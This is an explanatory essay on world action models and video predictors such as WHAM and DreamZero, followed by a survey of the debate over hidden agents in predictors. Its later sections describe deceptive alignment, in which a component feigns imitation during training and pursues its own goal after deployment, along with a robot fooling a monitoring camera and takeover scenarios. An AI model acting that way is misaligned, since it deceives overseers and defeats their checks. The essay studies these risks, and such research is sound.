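Dreamer 4's developers trained a network to predict the game and then taught it to choose actions. Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM) learns both at once, by predicting what comes next in recordings of people playing. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a tool for game designers. A designer gives WHAM a short piece of gameplay, and it generates several ways the scene could continue, including what the player does.

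### One network for the game and its player

WHAM learned from recordings of Bleeding Edge, a combat game for two teams of four. The game's studio, Ninja Theory, supplied about 500,000 individual sessions, or more than seven years of play. The recordings include the players' controller inputs, so the researchers didn't need an inverse dynamics model.

The researchers turned each recording into one long sequence of tokens, at ten frames per second. Each frame takes up 540 tokens, and the next 16 record the state of 12 buttons and two joysticks. A network with 1.6 billion parameters then learned to predict the next token from the last second of play. If $z_t$ is a frame and $a_t$ is the action that follows it, the network learns

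$$p(z_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, a_{<t})\; p(a_t \mid z_{\le t}, a_{<t}).$$

The first factor predicts the next frame from earlier frames and actions, so it is a world model. The second predicts the player's action from what is on the screen, so it is a cloned policy. WHAM can stand in for the game if a person supplies the actions, and it could stand in for the player if the real game supplied the frames. If neither is supplied, WHAM generates both the frames and the actions.

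WHAM has action tokens only for the player whose screen was recorded. The other seven players appear in the frames, so WHAM has to predict what they will do in order to predict what the screen will show.

### Consistency, diversity and persistence

Kanervisto and colleagues ran three kinds of tests, all on generated gameplay, so the results don't show how well WHAM would play the real game.

To test consistency, the researchers gave WHAM one second of real play and the actions the player took next, then compared the video it generated with the real footage. They did this for 1,024 ten-second clips. The match improved with more training, and larger models generally did better. The largest model could also generate up to two minutes of play that still looked like the same game.

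To test diversity, the researchers had WHAM generate the actions as well as the video, then measured how far its overall mix of button presses and joystick movements was from that of human players. Uniformly random actions scored 5.3, while WHAM's score was close to the distance between two random samples of human actions. However, a model that attacked as often as people do but at the wrong moments could also score well.

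The largest model matched human actions slightly less well than one with 894 million parameters. The researchers suspected that its training put too little weight on the player's actions, because only 16 of every 556 tokens describe them. Giving errors in those tokens ten times as much weight improved the match. The balance between frames and actions in the training loss can therefore affect how closely such a model copies people, even with the same recordings.

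To test persistence, the researchers edited an object or character into a scene and checked whether it was still there over the next second. With one edited frame, 45% to 58% of the additions lasted, depending on the type. With five edited frames in a row, 85% to 98% did.

In one of these clips, an enemy that the researchers had inserted attacked and damaged the player's character, though WHAM had no instruction to make it attack. Enemies in the recordings attack, so an attack is a likely continuation of a scene with an enemy in it. The clip shows that WHAM can represent an opponent well enough to continue a fight, but not that WHAM itself favors hurting the player. It would presumably continue a scene with an inserted teammate just as readily.

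### From imagined video to movement

Robotics researchers use the same idea in world action models, which derive a robot's movements from generated video or generate the two together. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a policy that derives actions for the company's humanoid robot, NEO, from video generated in response to a written instruction.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, treat policies, world models and inverse dynamics models as different predictions from one joint distribution of video and actions. Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action Images*, built a single network that can make several of these predictions. They drew the robot's actions as colored spots that track the gripper in several camera views, so that a video generator could process actions as video. During training, they hid different parts of the data.

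| What the network receives | What it fills in | What it acts as |
|---|---|---|
| First frame and an instruction | Video and actions | Policy |
| First frame and actions | Video | World model |
| Whole video | Actions | Inverse dynamics model |

Zhen and colleagues warn that a model that generates good video isn't necessarily a good policy, since it may generate plausible frames and still fail to decide how to act somewhere new.

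### DreamZero

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA built DreamZero from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that had already been trained on web video. The researchers added parts to read the robot's joint positions and produce motor commands, and trained the combined model on recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed robot.

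Training mixes noise into both the video and the actions, and the network learns how to remove it from both together. Ye and colleagues describe what this should teach it as a product of two predictions:

$$\pi(o_{\text{next}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, c, q) = \pi(o_{\text{next}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, c, q)\;\pi(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{next}}, q),$$

where $o$ is video, $a$ is the robot's actions, $c$ is the written instruction and $q$ is the position of the robot's joints. This is close to Morin and colleagues' formula for cloning from an IDM's labels. The instruction appears only in the first factor, which predicts the video. Given that video, the second factor works out how to move the motors, whatever the instruction was. A single network computes both, so they are not physically separate parts.

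When the robot is working, it repeats the following steps:

1. The network receives recent camera images, the joint positions and the instruction.
2. It starts from random noise and refines this into 1.6 seconds of future video and the 48 motor commands that go with it.
3. The robot carries out the commands while the network prepares the next ones.
4. The network discards the imagined video and adds real camera images to its memory, which covers 6.6 seconds.

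The last step keeps errors in the imagined video from building up, as they can in imagination training.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, which don't predict video. They trained all the models on the same recordings, though the strongest comparison models had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Every test used new surroundings and new objects, and the scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

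| Tasks | DreamZero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the robot recordings | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Absent from the robot recordings | 39.5% | 16.3% |

The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. Whatever the instruction was, the rival models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it, apparently a habit learned from recordings full of picking things up. DreamZero did better, but scores that include partial credit make it look more reliable than it is. On a different robot, with one arm, a version of DreamZero fully completed nine of its 40 attempts at new tasks, while two rivals completed five and three of theirs, also out of 40.

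### Whose behavior the robot carries out

Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the imagined video. If the video showed the arm doing the wrong thing, the robot generally did it too. A version built on a smaller video generator, with 5 billion parameters, scored 21% on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the larger version. Ye and colleagues say the smaller version's false predictions led to wrong movements.

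The match between video and movement doesn't prove that one causes the other, since both come from the same network and could share a mistake made earlier in the computation. Altering the imagined video and checking whether the movements change with it would test this more directly. Ye and colleagues also trained a faster version to choose actions while the imagined frames were still mostly noise. It scored 74% at clearing a table, not far below the slower version's 83%. Watching a fast version's imagined video before the robot moves may therefore be an unreliable way to catch bad behavior, because the video may be inaccurate even when the actions are good.

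The behavior DreamZero imagines comes from at least two groups of people. The people in the web video influenced the generator that DreamZero started from. The operators then supplied about 500 hours of recordings from 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Each day, they picked tasks such as tidying a table from a printed list. Once a task had 50 recordings, the researchers removed it, and the operators had to propose new ones. This produced varied data and let the operators influence which tasks the robot learned. In a smaller comparison, varied recordings gave a score of 50%, while the same amount of repetitive ones gave 33%. The researchers also filtered out idle moments, as NitroGen's developers did.

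A third group can be added with very little footage. Ye and colleagues filmed people doing nine of the new tasks, for 12 minutes in total, and trained DreamZero on the video without any action data. Its score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are large, at 7.6 and 10.4 points, and the original model hadn't had the additional training that went with the new footage. But if the gain is real, video of people was enough to change what the robot did, and a careless way of doing the task could presumably transfer too.

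### What an instruction fixes

Hou and colleagues describe a written instruction as a high-level action that specifies which future should happen, whereas motor commands specify how the robot moves. An instruction can therefore rule out most of the futures the model might otherwise predict, but the training data determines the details it doesn't specify.

We can see this by writing the model's choice between futures $v$ with Bayes' rule:

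$$p(v \mid c) \propto p(v)\, p(c \mid v).$$

Suppose that 80% of the people who clear a table in the recordings carry the glasses one at a time, and 20% stack them in a wobbly tower. The instruction "clear the table" describes both methods equally well, so a model given it would still predict the careful method 80% of the time. Adding "carefully" helps only if the word appears more often with careful behavior in the training data. If it appears in 30% of descriptions of the first method and 10% of descriptions of the second, the model would predict the careful method 92% of the time. An instruction can therefore select a task without settling how it is done, even when its writer took that for granted.

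Many of DreamZero's test instructions describe movements rather than purposes. The shoelace instruction was to grasp the two loops with both arms and move the arms apart until the laces came undone. A robot that follows this may have the goal of untying the shoe, or it may just produce the motion described. If there were a second knot underneath, a robot with that goal would keep working on it, if it had the skill. P2P's instruction to "press the red button" had the same ambiguity.

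### Praxis-1

In November 2026, the video-generation company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, its first world action model. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and actions together. Its inputs are camera images, the robot's state and a task, and developers fine-tune it for each type of robot. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) points out that people upload more video of ordinary life each day than any robot lab could record.

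One of the company's experiments compared pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of remotely operated robots. PyTorchKR's *Runway Praxis-1* (2026) reports that increasing the pretraining video from 10 to 1,000 hours reduced the robot's error in placing objects only modestly, from about 18 centimeters to about 16. With 1,000 hours, the error was 16.1 centimeters for web video and 16.0 for robot video, a difference well within the uncertainty, so web video was about as useful as robot video. Placement error measures skill, so we can't tell from it whether the two sources gave the robot different habits.

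On RoboLab-120, a robotics benchmark from NVIDIA, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts. The runner-up that Runway lists, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%, and luck could explain some of the gap. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a field test with the robot maker Noble Machines. After 30 minutes of examples of handling warehouse planks, the policy cleared a disorganized pile in six of ten attempts. Half an hour of examples can't cover much of what to do when a plank is cracked or someone is standing nearby, so in those situations the robot would depend heavily on what it had learned before.

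### Latent actions

WHAM was trained on video with recorded controller inputs, and DreamZero on video with recorded motor commands. Latent actions, which are learned codes for what changed between frames, let developers train a controllable world model on video that has neither.

In *Genie* (2024), Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with about 30,000 hours of web video of platform games. One part of the network takes the past frames and the next frame and outputs one of eight codes. Another part predicts the next frame from the past frames and the code. Each code carries only three bits, too few to describe a whole frame, so training favors using it for the change that most improves the prediction. In a platform game, that is often the movement of the player's character. After training, a person can play inside the generated video by picking the codes.

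To check that the codes affected the generated frames, Bruce and colleagues replaced the inferred codes with random ones and measured how much less closely the frames matched the real video. They also used the codes to label recordings of an expert playing CoinRun, and cloned a policy from those labels. The policy needed only 200 examples with real actions to translate codes into button presses, and then did as well as one trained on real actions throughout. In *ViPRA*, Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly pretrain a robot model on videos without action labels, then fine-tune it for continuous control.

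In everyday video, a code can capture other people's choices as well as irrelevant motion like the windmill in Wu and colleagues' example. Suppose someone filming in a kitchen turns left just as a child runs in from the right. A code that helps predict the next frame may include both the turn, which the person filming chose, and the child's entrance, which they didn't.

Garrido and colleagues encountered this in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), which used uncurated web video. They inferred codes from one video and applied them to another to see what the codes contained. Some could make a person enter the room in the second video. The codes also tended to describe changes at a particular place in the camera's view rather than the movements of a particular body, because the videos had no body in common.

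This could mislead a robot that plans by choosing codes. If its task is to get a door open, it might choose a code that represents somebody else opening the door. The world model would correctly predict an open door, but the robot has no action that makes the other person move.

Garrido and colleagues limited how much information each code could carry, which keeps a code from copying the next frame. This limit doesn't separate the camera holder's choices from other people's movements, since a small code can still describe a person entering a room. For planning, they trained a controller that translates known actions, such as a robot's movements, into codes, so the planner chooses among things the robot can do. With this controller, the model planned about as well as models trained on real actions.

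Another approach is to model controllable and uncontrollable changes separately within the world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Iso-Dream, that does this. The paper also cautions that a plausible prediction doesn't show that a model has captured the effects of a robot's actions. For example, a model can generate a realistic kitchen and still be wrong about which changes the robot could cause.

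### A detailed actor without a lasting goal

WHAM generated different players from the same second of play. One circled the starting area, and another headed straight for a pad that launches characters through the air. Each seems to have a purpose, but the purposes differ, and nothing carries over from one generated match to the next. Within a match, WHAM predicts from only the last second of play, so a generated player can keep heading somewhere only if the recent frames and actions make that likely.

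DreamZero's behavior is steadier, mainly because its instruction stays the same. The network discards each predicted future and generates a new one that fits the instruction and the latest camera images. The robot may therefore work toward one outcome for minutes without storing a plan. If the operator types a different instruction, the actor in the predicted video should start doing something else.

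So a model can represent an actor in detail without having a goal that persists between generations. But a short memory doesn't rule out such a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without remembering anything, and a network's weights, which stay the same between generations, could push its predictions toward the same outcome whichever actor it was predicting. Whether predictors have goals of this kind is disputed, but researchers could run a simple test on DreamZero. They could change its instruction halfway through a task and wait until the old footage had left its 6.6-second memory. If the robot kept returning to the first task, even after they had removed every trace of it from the scene, the aim would have to come from the weights.

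## The dispute over hidden agents inside predictors

Some AI safety researchers worry that a network trained only to predict could develop aims of its own. For a model that learned from Minecraft videos, this worry mixes three claims. The network might represent agents, for example by tracking whether the player on screen is a builder or a vandal. It might look ahead, working out where the player is going to predict the next step. Or it might steer, meaning that some part of the network shifts the predictions toward outcomes it favors, whoever is playing.

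Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the next. For example, a novelist can understand a murderer's character and plan the murder step by step without wanting anyone dead.

### Why training might produce an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. In the paper's terms, a mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs such a search, which doesn't mean that a separate agent is hiding inside it.

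Because the definition concerns what happens inside a network, the failed sword training could not by itself show that VPT's agent contained a mesa-optimizer.

Training might favor search when situations vary a lot. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model, in which training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend and each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits in every situation. It divides the rest among $N$ situations that each need a different policy, so each situation gets

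$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that supplies 10 bits in each situation uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, tuning the policy directly gives each one 100 bits, while building the search procedure gives each one 60. With 1,000 situations, direct tuning gives each one 1 bit, while search gives each one 10.5.

Search can also be a compact solution. A program that finds its way out of any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Finally, people often plan, so a network may need something like planning to predict them, and it could use the same process to choose its own outputs.

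Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks and the need to model people could both favor mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to meet an objective. Web video contains varied activities and many people. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure for fast computation to favor ready-made rules, and a behavioral clone that takes 20 actions a second has little time to search. They offered these points as theoretical considerations, gave no example of a dangerous mesa-optimizer, and wrote that the conditions that produce one were very poorly understood.

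### Simulators and their characters

Another view of predictors separates the network from the characters in its output. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) calls a predictive model a simulator and the things it generates simulacra. The essay is mostly about GPT, a language model, but it applies the term to any model trained to predict its data, including pixels and game states. Its main analogy is physics, where the same laws govern a person pursuing a goal and a rock rolling downhill, and the person's goal is not part of those laws.

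The essay proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. It can also simulate two agents with opposite goals in the same scene. If a story calls for the villain to fail, a good predictor makes the villain fail, however cleverly it has written the villain's plans. The enemy that attacked the player in WHAM's generated match fits this description.

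A policy's output can still do harm, because once its predictions control a mouse, a simulated vandal breaks blocks as effectively as a real one. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) describes this route from predictor to agent and a second one, in which developers use reinforcement learning to turn the predictor into an agent with a particular objective. Baker and colleagues took the second route when they rewarded VPT's clone for progress toward a diamond pickaxe.

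The simulator view doesn't rule out steering either. *Simulators* describes GPT as a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that any internal objective matches the training objective. A mesa-optimizer with a different objective would be an exception, so we can't use the view to show that a network has no aims of its own.

### When the predicted agent is an AI

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accept that large models may be predictors and ask what could still go wrong. They include models of images and video among these predictors, and treat all training data as the output of a kind of camera. Suppose a real camera monitors a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts the camera's picture will show a diamond whether the diamond stays there or a thief takes it and puts a convincing screen in front of the lens. A robot that chose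 whichever action led to the best-looking video could choose to put up the screen.

Their larger concern is that a predictor may predict the output of another AI system without its users realizing it. Asking for better performance makes this more likely. Suppose that AI agents made 1% of the screen recordings in an archive, that they complete a certain task flawlessly half the time, and that people do so 1% of the time. If a developer asks a model for a flawless recording, the probability that it should predict an AI at the controls is

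$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34.$$

These numbers are invented, but training data already contain some AI behavior. For example, STEVE-1 learned partly from games that VPT's agents had played. If the recorded AI has unwanted goals, an accurate predictor will reproduce the behavior those goals cause.

Despite these risks, Hubinger and colleagues consider careful use of predictors the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman abilities from large models. They think prediction is a simple objective, so a network trained to predict is more likely to learn that objective than another.

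### The case that imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept everyone's death. A network that took over the world and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator toward behavior that is hard to distinguish from a person's.

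The argument is only about extinction, so it doesn't rule out a perfect imitation of a vandal. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which Cohen and Hutter consider an extinction risk. A clone that later learns from rewards may fall between these two cases.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks because no person has ever been able to take over the world. There are no data on what people would do with overwhelming power, and some would probably use it to rule everyone else. The part about extinction is stronger, since rulers who let humanity die out would lose their own families and everyone who might admire them. People also tend to gain power slowly, and a faithful imitator would do the same. A clone's safety may therefore depend more on having roughly human abilities than on having human motives. That protection weakens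 if developers run huge numbers of copies or run them much faster than people can act.

### Six arguments that imitators are dangerous

Cohen and Hutter paraphrase six arguments for the opposite conclusion and rebut them. Most involve part of the network taking control of the rest.

To predict well, a network may have to choose what to attend to, such as a player's inventory or the zombie behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the part making these choices has a goal, accurate prediction, and that seizing the world's resources would serve that goal, as it would most others. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever had visible effects within the network's own computation, so the simplest account of those effects ends when the network outputs its prediction. An account that includes effects on the outside world needs extra rules about something that has never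 happened. A part that followed the simpler account would have no reason to try to influence the world. Their argument works well for a model that learns from a fixed archive, but less well if developers keep training a policy on the results of its own actions, because those results then appear in its data.

In 2016, Paul Christiano made a stranger argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A very good predictor weighs many explanations for its data. In one of them, intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast data that match human behavior, hoping that somebody's predictor is simulating them. Once the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, the beings add well-timed, deliberate errors that serve their own interests in our world. But they would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter point out that it is simpler to suppose the data come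 directly from one of those worlds, with no beings involved. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that such beings produce what we experience in our own lives.

David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". An imitator that saw only excellent performances of a task might learn the simpler rule, and the best possible way to do almost anything might include taking control of whatever could interfere. Cohen and Hutter answer that a network has to fit all its data, so the rule it learned would be "act like a person, except in these few contexts", which isn't simple. They add that no recording shows someone taking over the world to make sure they finish a task. This is compatible with the work on KL penalties by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, because their ideal imitator assigns only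 a tiny probability to switching to reward maximization, so imitation by itself would rarely produce the switch.

In a scenario that Gwern Branwen described in 2022 as plausible but not likely, a model that imitates text treats its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story until the AI takes over. Cohen and Hutter think someone would probably have to set this up deliberately. Even then, they argue, the model would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a character conquering the world without being able to supply a working plan. This reply doesn't rule out harm that ordinary authors do know how to cause, such as by writing a convincing scam email. It also depends on the authors being human, an assumption that Hubinger and colleagues question in their work on predictors.

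Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter respond that human planning is often a bit lazy, and that predicting it doesn't require the kind of planning that would use every resource in reach. They add that a planning routine takes in a goal, some possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan, which something else has to carry out. For example, a video model that works out how an opponent will set up an ambush produces a picture of an ambush. A cloned policy can likewise predict other players' plans without carrying them out. But it performs the actions it predicts the demonstrator would take, so it would carry out the demonstrator's plan, although with the demonstrator's limits.

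The last argument, deceptive alignment, comes from the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers. A network might contain a component that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. This component would imitate people well so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning and give two reasons to doubt that the argument applies to imitators.

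One objection is that the component would need unusual beliefs. It would have to believe that the world continues after the next training update and that the updated network is still "itself", although imitation requires neither belief. The other objection is that training would gradually remove the component. Another part of the network has to do the actual imitating, so the component's only useful job during training is to approve that part's output. "A rock could do that," they write. Each update should therefore tend to replace the component with something simpler or give it more useful work.

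They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture and gets more complicated when the two parts share parameters. The point about beliefs also seems weak for a network that learns from the internet, where many articles and videos explain how developers train and deploy AI.

### A bound for an imitator that asks for help

These rebuttals make danger less plausible but don't put an upper bound on its probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved such a bound for their cautious imitator, which asks the demonstrator for help when its explanations of the demonstrator conflict. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem limits how likely it is with the imitator acting instead. The theorem holds even if the imitator starts out knowing nothing. It also doesn't require the world to reset, so it covers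 cases in which one mistake changes everything afterwards.

A simplified calculation shows why such a bound is possible. Assume that the true explanation of the demonstrator is always among those the imitator considers, and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. If the demonstrator would take action $a$ with probability $\pi_d(a)$, the imitator takes it unaided with at most that probability. With probability $q$ it asks for help, and the demonstrator then chooses. Altogether,

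$$P(a) \le \pi_d(a) + q\,\pi_d(a) = (1+q)\,\pi_d(a).$$

Multiplying these factors along every path to an event $E$ gives

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(E) \le e^{Q}\, P_{\text{demonstrator}}(E),$$

where $Q$ is the largest total of the help probabilities on any such path. If $Q$ is 3, something with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator has a chance of at most about 20 in a million under the imitator.

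The bound is useful only for events that the demonstrator would rarely cause, and it does not cover ordinary clones such as VPT and FDM-1, which never query a demonstrator.

### A chess predictor that tracks the players' skill

Researchers have looked inside several networks for signs of agents or planning, mostly in games, where they can check their findings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in written records of 16 million online chess games. The models were not given the rules.

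Karvonen then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In the larger model, a probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained copy was 69.3% accurate, so the model had learned something about skill beyond what a probe can get from random processing of the text.

To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen found a direction in its activity that separates strong players from weak ones, then shifted the activity toward the strong or the weak side during games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. The table shows the larger model's win rates.

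| Starting position | Unchanged | Pushed toward strong play | Pushed toward weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the second row may be explained by the random moves looking like weak play, which leads the model to predict more weak play. A clone would make the same kind of inference if it treated its own mistake as evidence of who is playing.

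This result is strong evidence that a predictor can represent a trait of the person it predicts, and that this representation affects its output. It also counts against the idea that this model was trying to win, because a network trying to win would have no reason to play below its ability after a bad start, while a simulator of human games would. But skill is different from a goal, and the experiment didn't test whether the model represents what different players want.

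### Look-ahead learned from a planner

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass. The network learned by predicting the results of searches by an earlier model, so it is close to a clone of a demonstrator that plans.

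The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one couldn't. For each, they made a slightly altered position and copied the network's activity for one square from the altered position into the original. The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. In one layer, copying its activity reduced the odds of the correct current move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the activity for the most important unrelated square would lower a 50% probability only to about 37%.

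Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of a future move back to the square of the current move. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. These results are evidence that the network looks ahead along a single line of play in difficult puzzles. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which would be closer to search.

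*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network looks ahead. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one promising line, the network often switched to an alternative. A probe also recovered some information about the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, but with low accuracy.

But look-ahead doesn't always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first partway through the network, but the final output favored another move. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, and in 97.0% of them the network's estimate of its winning chances also favored the correct move.

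The later layers tended to favor safer moves, while many of the solutions required sacrificing a piece. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from this caution, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The search procedure used in training, when run on the same positions, strongly favored the correct moves. The network had probably learned that caution usually helps and applied this in positions where it didn't.

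A network can contain a planner and still act on habit. This matters for the debate over mesa-optimizers because finding search inside a clone would not show that the search controls its behavior. The cautious layers push the output in a consistent direction, but a habit that helped in most training games explains this without any hidden aim.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, though it might look aimless to an observer.

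A follow-up study identified where the network stores the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found internal maps of the board, each associated with a direction. High activity at a square in the "right" map, for instance, means that a box there will go right. The network builds a route in the following way:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
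2. It extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps.
4. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

Erasing the contents of the 59 maps that hold paths lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other maps lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers could change the network's action in 88.1% of cases by editing the path maps.

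This looks a lot like internal search, and it is the most detailed evidence of planning among these studies. But the network learned from rewards, not by predicting recordings, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produces such a planner. The plans also served the goal the designers had rewarded, getting boxes onto targets.

### Routes through generated mazes

Video generators can also solve some mazes. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) calls their frame-by-frame output "chain-of-frames" and compares it to the written steps that language models use for reasoning. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) introduces a set of maze tasks, VR-Bench, to test the idea.

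Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, studied when a video generator's route becomes fixed. Their generators, like DreamZero, refine random noise into video step by step, all frames at once. The researchers gave them a picture of a maze in which an elf had to reach a gift without falling into a lake, then decoded the unfinished video after each step. In small mazes, the pattern of movement after 5 of 40 steps was already 93% similar to the final one. Most of the remaining steps only sharpened the picture.

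Newman and colleagues describe this as early commitment to a plan. A simpler explanation is that these generators form the broad layout of any video before the details, and in a maze the route is part of the layout. The model could produce a route early without comparing it with others.

The video model's mistakes fit this explanation. Randomly selected videos succeeded 40.7% of the time in the smallest mazes and 1.8% of the time in the largest. The model usually failed on routes of about 12 steps or more, while the density of obstacles made almost no difference. The researchers raised success on long mazes from 7% to 67% by generating many rough videos, keeping the most promising, and joining several together. But a separate program that knew the locations of the elf, the gift and the obstacles scored the candidates, which means that much of the search happened outside the video model. The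 experiment shows that a generator can sometimes produce purposeful movement toward a distant target, but this is weaker evidence of look-ahead than the chess results.

### Where steering could survive

None of these experiments found a component that steers predictions toward its own ends, but they weren't designed to look for one. Training discourages steering in situations the training data covers. Suppose players in some situation break a neighbor's block 10% of the time, and a component raises the model's prediction to 15%. This adds about 0.011 to the model's average loss in that situation, so training pushes the prediction back down.

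If the situation comes up in only one frame in a million, however, the overall loss rises by about one hundred-millionth, an increase that training may never correct. In situations that the footage doesn't contain, steering doesn't raise the loss. A model's accuracy on ordinary video is therefore weak evidence of whether it would steer in those situations.

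## Changed scenes and simulated worlds: testing what a policy pursues

To find out what a policy pursues, researchers have to put it in situations that its training video didn't cover. They can alter a real scene or a conventional simulation, or have a video model generate the altered scene. Robotics researchers have tried both, mainly to test how reliable their robots are, but some of the failures they recorded are also evidence about goals.

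### Grasping a bottle that isn't there

LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, normally tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects in almost the same places. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. They moved objects, changed their color or size, reworded instructions, substituted related tasks and altered the surroundings. They gave three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, 50 attempts at each task.

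All three models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at the ordinary tasks, but success fell to nearly zero when the objects moved or the task changed. One exception was pi0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects moved.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a robot whose task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle had usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still picked up the dressing. They conclude that the models had memorized movements and layouts instead of learning the task.

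The empty grasp is the strongest evidence for this. A robot trying to get the dressing into the basket would have no reason to grasp at nothing, unless it failed to notice that the bottle was gone. The soup is more ambiguous, because a robot whose goal was to fill the basket might also take the soup. There is no correct response to "xxx". If a robot has only ever received one instruction in a given scene, it can ignore the words and still make no mistakes in training.

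The drop in success is even less informative about goals. OpenVLA and pi0 always failed once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, which suggests they could no longer pick it up. A test of goals works only if the policy keeps its skills, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses LIBERO-PRO and reports 200 attempts for each combination of task group and change. It lists the results separately because an average could hide that a policy handles new wording but not new positions.

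### Robots in generated video

Building many altered scenes by hand is slow, and some are too dangerous to try. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's robotics team used a video generator, Veo 2, instead. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could generate what a robot's four cameras would show next from their current images and a series of planned arm positions. The policy then acted inside the generated video, as in imagination training, except that the policy did not learn from it.

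The team used the simulator to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which had learned from people remotely operating two-armed robots. The tests covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with typos or in another language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. For comparison, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, although its success rates were lower than the real ones.

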